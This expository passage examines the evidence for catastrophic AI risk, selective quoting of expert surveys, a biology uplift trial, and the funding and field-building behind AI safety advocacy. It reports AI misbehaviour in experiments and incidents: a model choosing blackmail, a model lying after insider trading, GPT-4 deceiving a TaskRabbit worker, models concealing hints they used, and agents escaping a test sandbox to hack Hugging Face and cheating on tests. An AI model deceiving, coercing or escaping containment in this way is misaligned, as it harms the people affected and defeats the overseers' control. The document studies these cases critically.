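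Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming. Much of it relied on anecdotes, and many studies had no proper control condition, a comparison case that differs only in the factor under study. Researchers had no agreed theory of what counts as scheming, and they described models with words such as "pretending" or "willing" that the results did not justify.

One of their examples is a story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots, and claimed to be blind so that the worker would do it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The full transcript is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

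They also argued that a sinister cover story can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. If researchers instruct a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better, nobody will be frightened if it then alternates between the two. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict, but when it wavers, some researchers report that it resists being switched off.

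Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had described how the blackmail scenario blocked other solutions and put the model under strong pressure. They argued that the experiment showed that models can behave harmfully, but not how likely they are to do so in a less contrived situation.

Anthropic's researchers said in their defence that they had deliberately made the scenario extreme to find dangerous behaviour before it occurred in real use. Similarly, an engineer who drives a car into a wall to test it isn't claiming that people usually drive that way. Other researchers, who found that a model would trade on inside information and then lie about it, made a more limited claim and called their result an "existence proof". One clear case is enough to refute the belief that a model would never do this, though it can't show that models usually do.

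Summerfield and colleagues replied to such arguments that a single case may be a fluke, so researchers need to reproduce it and count how often it occurs. They also rejected the idea that high stakes justify weaker evidence. People can take precautions against a danger without pretending it has been proved.

The blackmail experiment holds up better against this criticism than the TaskRabbit story does. Anthropic ran it many times, reported the rate and found the same behaviour in other companies' models. It is good evidence that training had not made these models refuse blackmail under all circumstances. Its weakness is that it gave the models a compromising secret and only two options, a situation that seldom arises in real companies.

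### Whose ten percent?

Members of the public can't easily judge such experiments, so campaigners often cite what experts believe. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that asks scientists who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of the field. About 15 percent of those invited to its 2023 survey took part, or 2,778 people. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

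These two averages differ because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 1, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is the middle answer, 5 percent, but the mean is 15.4 percent. A campaigner can cite the survey's mean and say that the average researcher sees a 14 percent chance of catastrophe, while a sceptic can cite its median and say that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance, and both numbers are correct.

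Small changes in the question also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked some participants about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so this probability should be lower than the one for AI catastrophe from any cause. The participants were probably giving rough impressions rather than careful calculations. Only 162 people answered that version of the question in the 2022 survey, but campaigners at the Center for Humane Technology used it to claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI.

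*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses a survey to examine why estimates differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. He also sent the survey to LinkedIn contacts and to AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. His 111 respondents were therefore far from a random sample, and he acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

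Of these respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42 percent agreed that human-level AI for science was too far away to worry about. At least a fifth must have agreed with both of the first two statements, so a campaigner who quotes the 77 percent and a sceptic who quotes the 43 percent may be partly quoting the same people.

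Field found that people who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less, and suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was only 0.23 between disagreeing that people overstate the risks and knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. And when Field gave respondents short texts about AI, including some warnings, their views hardly changed.

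The summary of his paper also makes the experts look less informed than they were. It says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

A single person's estimate can change even more when others repeat it to the public. In September 2026, Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, asked its supporters to write to Congress in favour of a ban on superintelligence. Its page, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, claims that "top AI scientists" see "a greater-than-10% chance" of AI wiping out humanity. The letter below it cites only one source for the number, the September post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

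CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted Hubinger's post. In it, he used "we" for the belief that AI could kill all humans, but "I" for the probability ("I personally think it is >10% within the next decade"). International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported a second post, in which he said current models pose a "low" risk. He was worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

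Other outlets changed different details. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left out "more than", and the summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the number and the time frame, but added a joke that the odds were slightly worse than those of a New York football team reaching the playoffs.

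| Text | Whose estimate | Probability | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | The next decade | None |
| Maxwell | An Anthropic researcher's | 10% | 10 years | "Without proper safeguards" |
| Tom's Hardware | An Anthropic safety researcher's | More than 10% | The next 10 years | None |
| Food & Water Watch, opening text | "Top AI scientists" | More than 10% | None | None |
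| Food & Water Watch, letter to Congress | Anthropic's "Alignment Science Lead" | More than 10% | None | None |

Food & Water Watch could have found better support for its claim. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. The claim that several leading scientists hold such views is therefore defensible, but the group presented one man's estimate as if it came from many.

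### Biological weapons

Campaigners have long argued that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps within two or three years. That year, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without a scientific background had obtained alarming advice from chatbots within an hour. But no comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots had added. In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND made such comparisons, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using AI. Both studies tested people's answers and plans, not their work in a laboratory.

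Developers became more worried as their models improved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices substantial help with such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new product in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could provide such help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put the question to a practical test. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone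 on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The researchers used a harmless one.)

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that was not significant.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

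So few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the rates they found, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI made success less likely.

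Both sceptics and campaigners could quote this trial selectively. A sceptic could say that AI does not help novices make viruses, without mentioning the trial's limited ability to detect a benefit, while a campaigner could say that AI makes novices 40 percent more likely to succeed and omit that this figure comes from a later analysis and is compatible with no benefit. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially help people complete complex procedures but may have given a modest benefit. They also warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them would improve.

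The trial is consistent with the developers' precautions. The developers made only the weak claim that they could not rule out a danger, and the trial's range of plausible results is too wide to rule it out either. But the trial weakens one common argument for alarm. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and many people inferred that the models would also make novices competent in a laboratory. In 2025 that inference was at best premature. The trial can't show how much the more capable models of 2026 would help.

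### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, could hack computer systems. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the blackmail experiment, which sceptics could dismiss because everything in it was fictional, the break-in affected a real company. According to CBS News, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged within weeks that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks.

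Tom's Hardware later reported that the agents collaborated and took thousands of separate actions to break out of the test environment, and that they were loose on the open internet for several days.

These events are stronger evidence than a contrived scenario, because the victim was real and the testers had not meant to provoke an attack on it. They show that agents can cooperate to do something their developers have not authorised, and that a leading company could not contain them. But the testers had asked the agents to hack, even if Hugging Face was not an authorised target. Tom's Hardware wrote of agents collaborating to cheat on tests, not to survive or gain power over people.

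Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, called such events "warning shots". Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes him as hoping that they would make agreements between American AI companies more realistic. The metaphor implies that a worse event will follow. That may be right, but the attack alone doesn't establish it.

News reports sometimes linked incidents involving agents to the risk of extinction without arguing for the link. Tom's Hardware gave Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, described the agents' escape immediately afterward, and said the estimate followed "increasingly alarming reports" about agents. Readers could easily think he had based his estimate on these incidents, although he had called the risk from current models low.

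Someone less worried can describe the same attack as a failure of ordinary computer security. Researchers have known for years that AI systems exploit loopholes to get high scores, and here the testers left a loophole that led to the internet. On this account, the remedy is better isolation, not an international halt. The reports of agents cheating on tests fit this account, but the account leaves out how the agents worked together to escape. Isolation may also get harder as agents become better at finding weaknesses.

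Some accounts made the incident sound smaller than it was. CBS News wrote that "an artificial intelligence model" had gone rogue, and Tom's Hardware at first referred to "an OpenAI agent". Both phrases suggest a single culprit. "Rogue" also suggests rebellion, and Summerfield and colleagues had warned against that kind of language.

### Academic papers and the sceptics' own selection

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how peer-reviewed papers argue for or against an existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 188 publications. They removed those that did not focus on the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how its author defined AI, estimated probabilities and dates, and dealt with the political and economic conditions that AI depends on.

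Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Authors often described AI in human terms or assumed that it would become conscious as it became more capable. Many calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe, and Bareis and colleagues argued that such numbers make speculation look more objective than it is. Almost none considered whether shortages of chips, money or electricity might slow AI down. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence require much stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

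This is a serious criticism of the papers in the sample, but not of all the evidence about AI risk. AI researchers publish much of their experimental work as preprints or company reports, which such databases often miss. Bareis and colleagues acknowledged that their search did not capture every scientific view. It also predated the blackmail experiment and the attack on Hugging Face. They openly want policymakers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcomes and more to how companies build and use AI now, and their judgements about which claims are speculative depend partly on that position.

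Their own account of the debate contains some questionable retellings. For example, they count the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who brought existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

*Lessons from a Chimp* contains a similar slip. It discusses an experiment in which researchers gave AI models a hint about the right answer to a question, then checked whether the models mentioned the hint when explaining their reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues first report that the models mentioned it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. Later they write that the models failed to mention it about 20 to 30 percent of the time, which makes the problem look much smaller. The first version matches the original experiment. This looks like an honest mistake, but a sceptic who quoted the second version would be repeating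 a false claim from a respectable source.

Journalists also make broad claims on the sceptics' behalf. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, without citing a survey, that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". In Field's small sample, fewer than half agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. The Inquirer's claim could still be true, because it concerns only "imminent" danger. A researcher who gives AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction within a century could agree with it and still want governments to act.

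## How money, training and research groups built the field

When the Singularity Institute opened in 2000, almost nobody earned a living by working on catastrophic AI risk. Today a graduate can study the subject with donor funding, train under an experienced researcher and find a job at a company, a charity or a government agency. People in the AI safety community call the work that produced this change field-building, which means creating the jobs, training, funding and meeting places that turn a concern into a profession. *Building the field of AI safety*, a page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes the aim as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community".

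Many of the tests and surveys that campaigners cite come from organisations that exist because of this work. Those organisations' origins and funding are therefore relevant to how far to trust their findings.

### From mailing lists to a payroll

Campos and Schiff tell the field's history from the donors' side in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They trace it to transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits. Nick Bostrom and members of what is now MIRI discussed these ideas on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*. Few people at MIRI or at Bostrom's Oxford institute had a background in technical AI research, but the two groups wrote most of the early influential texts. Researchers still use their vocabulary, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's readiness to let people correct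 it or switch it off).

These ideas reached more readers through LessWrong, a shared blog built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on thinking more rationally. In the early 2010s its readers increasingly mixed with effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, eventually began recommending AI safety to students as a career.

Until about 2015 a small group of private donors paid for most of this work. Then Elon Musk made a large gift to the new Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI. The following year Open Philanthropy, a foundation that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a programme on AI risk under Holden Karnofsky. The foundation soon became the field's main source of grants.

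The new money also strengthened a school of thought that differed from MIRI's. MIRI's staff expected AI to improve suddenly and thought making it safe would be extremely hard. Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress, which would give people time to learn from experiments on existing systems. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described faults that an ordinary engineer could study. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so. Campos and Schiff credit such work with bringing the subject into mainstream academic research.

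Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI before leaving. Amodei started Anthropic, and Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose project for testing AI models later became the independent organisation METR. By the time ChatGPT made AI a political subject, the field already had people in the leading companies and a funder, Open Philanthropy, which quickly increased its grants for policy work.

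### How much money, and how many people

Most of the sums below come from Campos and Schiff. The most recent comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an AI news publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $10 million | Future of Life Institute | 2015 |
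| Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others | $1 billion, pledged | OpenAI, then a non-profit | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | OpenAI | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | $330 million in total | The whole field | By 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million | Groups working on "transformative AI" | January 2024 to late 2025 |

OpenAI later wrote that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a small part of the $1 billion they had pledged. The foundation's two totals add up to more than half a billion dollars, but they may leave out some grants from 2023. The legal scholar John Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy* (2024), estimated that donors had committed more than $10 billion to effective altruism, but that sum includes unspent money and covers malaria nets and animal welfare as well as AI.

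Relying on a few rich donors is risky. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to effective altruist and AI safety projects. That November his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Campos and Schiff argue that a movement with many small donors would have been more resilient.

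Donors also struggle to find out what their grants achieve. An environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but donors have no such measure for a catastrophe that has not happened. Effective altruists make the question harder by asking what would have happened without the grant. If ten other teams are about to find the same result, paying an eleventh team achieves little.

This reasoning led to a long dispute over the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics in the AI safety community say the grant helped the company speed up AI and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded foundation some say in how the company developed. Both positions depend on what other investors would have done, which nobody can observe.

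Headcounts are less precise than the funding figures. Stephen McAleese, who writes on the community's forums, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 three years earlier. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The field is tiny compared with the AI industry, but large enough to be a profession with its own conferences and career ladder.

Any such count depends on who belongs to the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that it conflicts with how people in the field talk, since many have catastrophes from future systems in mind. The simple definition would also include people who test face recognition for racial bias, so the total would be much higher.

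### How a newcomer gets in

Universities offered no degree in AI safety, so early donors could not use diplomas to pick promising people. Instead, they paid for online courses, discussion forums and training programmes, and often backed people without the usual academic background.

The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for several months. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of MATS and also for ARENA, which teaches technical skills. Graduates can apply to non-profits such as Redwood Research or to the safety teams of the large AI companies.

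The path into government developed later. Bliss found that effective altruists had long advised law students to take highly paid jobs and give the money away because, as one person told him, "litigation is useless, law is useless". Within a few years, donors were paying lawyers to work on AI directly. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Christiano became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI.

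Some insiders doubt the value of so much recruitment. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. It argues that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

### Four channels for the same ideas

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), they describe it as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and whom policymakers consult. They analyse four channels through which the network recruits people and produces knowledge.

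- **Online community-building** includes the forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and reads other members' safety papers in her spare time.
- **Forecasting** gives a worry about the future a date or a probability, which people can use when they choose a career or a grant.
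- **Research papers** turn the shared concepts into technical problems. Many appear on forums or as preprints, without waiting for peer review.
- **Prize competitions** pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the community considers important.

They argue that these practices reinforce one another. For instance, a forecast may persuade a student to apply for a fellowship, and she may then write a paper that the next forecaster cites. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring the shared assumptions with them.

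The analysis explains how the ideas can spread, but it doesn't measure how many people each channel persuaded. Some forum readers surely remained unconvinced, and many researchers became interested in the subject in other ways. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, built neural networks for decades before he began to warn about them.

Ahmed is critical of the field. The description of a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, presents the field as a community sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency". The special issue that published her paper also took a clear position. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish.

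### Lawyers who choose their cause last

Bliss was more sympathetic to the community. For five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed the Legal Priorities Project, a small research organisation of lawyers concerned with the long-term future, and sat in on 59 of its online meetings. Over three years, he also conducted 53 interviews with its staff, its affiliates and advocates elsewhere, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops. He discloses that he went from observer to participant, that he generally agrees existential risk matters, and that he let the people he studied comment on a draft.

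Bliss's main finding is that the lawyers he studied used what he calls the "priorities methodology". Unlike civil rights lawyers, who usually start with a group of people who have a grievance, they tried to start without any cause and asked where they could do the most good. They compared problems by three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects and how badly), neglect (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how feasible progress is).

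Early in the study, the Legal Priorities Project concentrated on engineered pandemics. Its members thought AI was important and neglected but saw little that lawyers could do about it. As governments began to consider AI rules, lawyers could do more, and the organisation shifted its attention to AI.

After the lawyers chose a cause, they reasoned backwards from their goal. One internal document began with a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". Reaching that world would require policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. The organisation would therefore need relationships with policymakers, which it would build by first approaching groups that already worked with them. At each step the lawyers asked what would happen if they did nothing. They even debated at length whether to comment on a draft United Nations declaration on future generations, since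 the same hours might achieve more elsewhere.

This method almost reverses that of Becker's crusader, who begins with an evil and can't rest until it is gone. It is less neutral than it looks, because its results depend on estimates of how likely and how severe each danger is, and for AI many of those estimates come from the same community. Anyone who also counts all the people who might live in the future will find that almost any plausible risk of extinction matters more than other causes.

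Bliss also describes community norms that favour uncertainty and dissent. His interviewees held their moral views loosely, and some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian". They treated their plans as provisional and looked for measurements that might prove them wrong. The Legal Priorities Project encouraged Bliss to criticise it, and one interviewee told him that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated".

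People who describe their own group as open to criticism may be flattering it. The organisation's move from another existential risk to AI is better evidence of openness, because it shows that members acted on new information. But donors and governments were also turning to AI at the time, and Bliss did not observe members concluding that existential risk was the wrong priority.

### Britain changes course

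British policy changed quickly in 2023, which offers a test of what this preparation achieved. In March the government published a white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators, who would apply principles such as fairness and transparency. It mentioned existential risk only in passing. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The government said the taskforce would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, so the money was partly meant for industry.

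On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bliss notes that his office then acknowledged an existential risk from AI for the first time. In June Sunak announced the summit held at Bletchley Park that November. He also appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce. By the summit the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

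In September, Politico's article *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* connected this change to people with ties to effective altruism. The taskforce's first progress report, published the same month, partly supports that account. The taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano, and its partners included the Center for AI Safety and the testing project that became METR. But the board also included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a senior doctor, and another partner was an ordinary computer security firm.

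Effective altruists ask what would have happened without a given effort. In this case, some official response was likely even without two decades of field-building. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, Hinton had resigned from Google, three powerful companies were telling Sunak about the danger, and he wanted Britain to lead in something. The field could supply the content of that response at short notice. It had people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a vocabulary for describing what might go wrong. Researchers on discrimination or labour also had detailed proposals in the same months, but these shaped the summit much less.

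*AI safety on whose terms?*, by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, argued in *Science* that year that the technical agenda governments were relying on could not answer the critical questions. It called for research on the people and institutions around AI as well as on the models. US Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

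Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats her remark as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. He analyses "AI safety" as a boundary object, something that lets groups cooperate because each can understand it in its own way. This helps explain how so many governments could sign one declaration at Bletchley, but it also makes their signatures limited evidence of their priorities. Sunak himself combined warnings about losing control of AI with a promise not to rush into regulation.

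### Is the field a monoculture?

Critics suspect that a field with so few donors, a shared vocabulary and its own forums will mostly confirm its founders' beliefs. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", a phrase from Lazar and Nelson, and think rationalist culture is partly responsible.

According to Transformer's article, researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often live, work and date within the same circle. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win the trust of existing members, even if they already work in AI alignment.

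Such habits may be harmless in a small profession, but they do harm when the whole group follows the same fashion. Many young researchers have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a prominent member of the field, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the preferences of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Academic specialists in language processing complain that the newcomers ignore their conferences and rediscover existing methods.

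The field's defenders can answer that its researchers gathered around the few donors who took them seriously because they could not get grants or a hearing elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Federal agencies have shown little interest in paying for alignment research. Peer review is also slow for a subject whose latest models change every few months.

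Universities' lack of interest explains how the field became insular, but it is a weaker excuse now for publishing only on a forum. Saphra herself says that safety has become a "super hot topic" in computer science departments and that they have plenty of students.

The claim that the field rewards dissent has better support. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, who were asked to give their own views without deferring to others. They disagreed considerably about strategy, and several named insularity among the community's mistakes. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes because its leaders feared it might be speeding up AI. Coefficient Giving funds the publication that printed the criticisms above.

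Most of these disputes are about what to do about the danger: whether to pause, whether to work at Anthropic, and which research will help. The field is therefore not a monoculture in the narrow sense of everyone having the same plan. Its members agree much more that catastrophic AI risk deserves a career, which is unsurprising because they have chosen to work on it. People who look into the subject and conclude that the risk is negligible usually do something else, so the opinions of those who remain can't show how convincing the arguments are to everyone who hears them.

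Outside checks could correct for this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person classified the papers. New papers may also lack replications because nobody has had time to attempt them.

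Still, the contrast fits what Bliss observed. A culture that prizes uncertainty would lead authors to admit their limitations readily. Independent verification also requires money for researchers whose next job does not depend on the people they are checking. In AI safety, much of the available money still comes from the same few donors.

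## How campaigners reached the public and the legislatures

For most of its history, the AI safety community tried to persuade researchers, executives and officials, and paid little attention to voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives two reasons. Many people in the field believed that a small group of very capable people could solve the problem on their own. They also feared that publicity would draw more companies into a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* as a warning, but the book helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

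By 2026 much of the community had turned to persuading the public and legislators. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, had started a non-profit to study how AI could evade human control, but he concluded that there was now plenty of such research and too few people who could explain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February. In March Soares spoke at a protest against the AI race in San Francisco.

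That protest drew a couple of hundred people at most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Campaigners therefore had to find an audience and then decide how much to talk about extinction rather than things that already worried people.

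### Buying an audience

ControlAI drew far more views by paying creators with existing audiences than through its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on its channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make with it received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

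These figures measure how many people the campaigners reached, not how many they persuaded. Many people who clicked on SciShow presumably came for the science and may have skipped the sponsor's message. Even Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the show, said he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes all the points of view seriously.

Other groups pay for training and production. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of their posts in that time to concern AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in connection with jobs. About 70 percent of her TikTok audience are women, whom AI safety groups have rarely reached. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000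 a month on them.

In February 2026 the institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", which would pay for more than six years of media grants at that monthly rate. The ads targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs describes two of them in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The campaign's endorsers include Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

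### What viewers learn about the sponsor

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions and shows a short notice at the start of such videos. The US Federal Trade Commission expects people paid for an endorsement to disclose the payment clearly, though it wrote its guidance mainly for products and services.

These rules suit a sponsored episode better than a fellowship. A Frame fellow who posted twenty videos in eight weeks had to devote twelve of them to AI, but the fellowship sponsored none of them individually. It isn't obvious which of the twelve should carry a notice, or whether a mention on the creator's profile would be enough.

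Even a clear notice may leave out what a viewer most needs to know. People who learn that ControlAI paid for a video still have to look up the fact that it lobbies for a ban on superintelligence. A fuller disclosure would include what the sponsor is lobbying for and whether it had any say over the script.

The Future of Life Institute's ads openly demand regulation, but the lines that Combs quotes mention neither extinction nor superintelligence. After seeing an ad, a parent in Iowa might support rules on chatbots for children without realising that the institute also wants to prohibit the most advanced AI. Campaigners often lead with their most popular argument, and nothing in the quoted lines is false. But that parent's support for regulation is weak evidence that voters share the institute's main concern.

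### Coalitions and what they leave out

In March 2026 a broad coalition announced a declaration of 34 principles for AI. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, lists the declaration's five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate accountability. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Steve Bannon and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader. The specific demands included labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

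These groups worry about AI for different reasons. Unions represent people whose work AI might replace or imitate, religious groups care about human dignity, Nader has spent decades trying to hold corporations to account, and Bannon distrusts Silicon Valley. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who helped coordinate the project, gave them a common opponent. He said a small number of companies were in a "race to replace" people and wanted to build superintelligence, which could do every human job. In those remarks he described superintelligence as a threat to jobs, not to survival, so a union could oppose it without taking a view on extinction.

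The themes are just as open to interpretation. A teacher may think "keeping humans in charge" is about software that grades pupils, while an AI safety researcher may think it is about superintelligence. Their signatures don't show which principle each would choose if a legislature offered to adopt only one.

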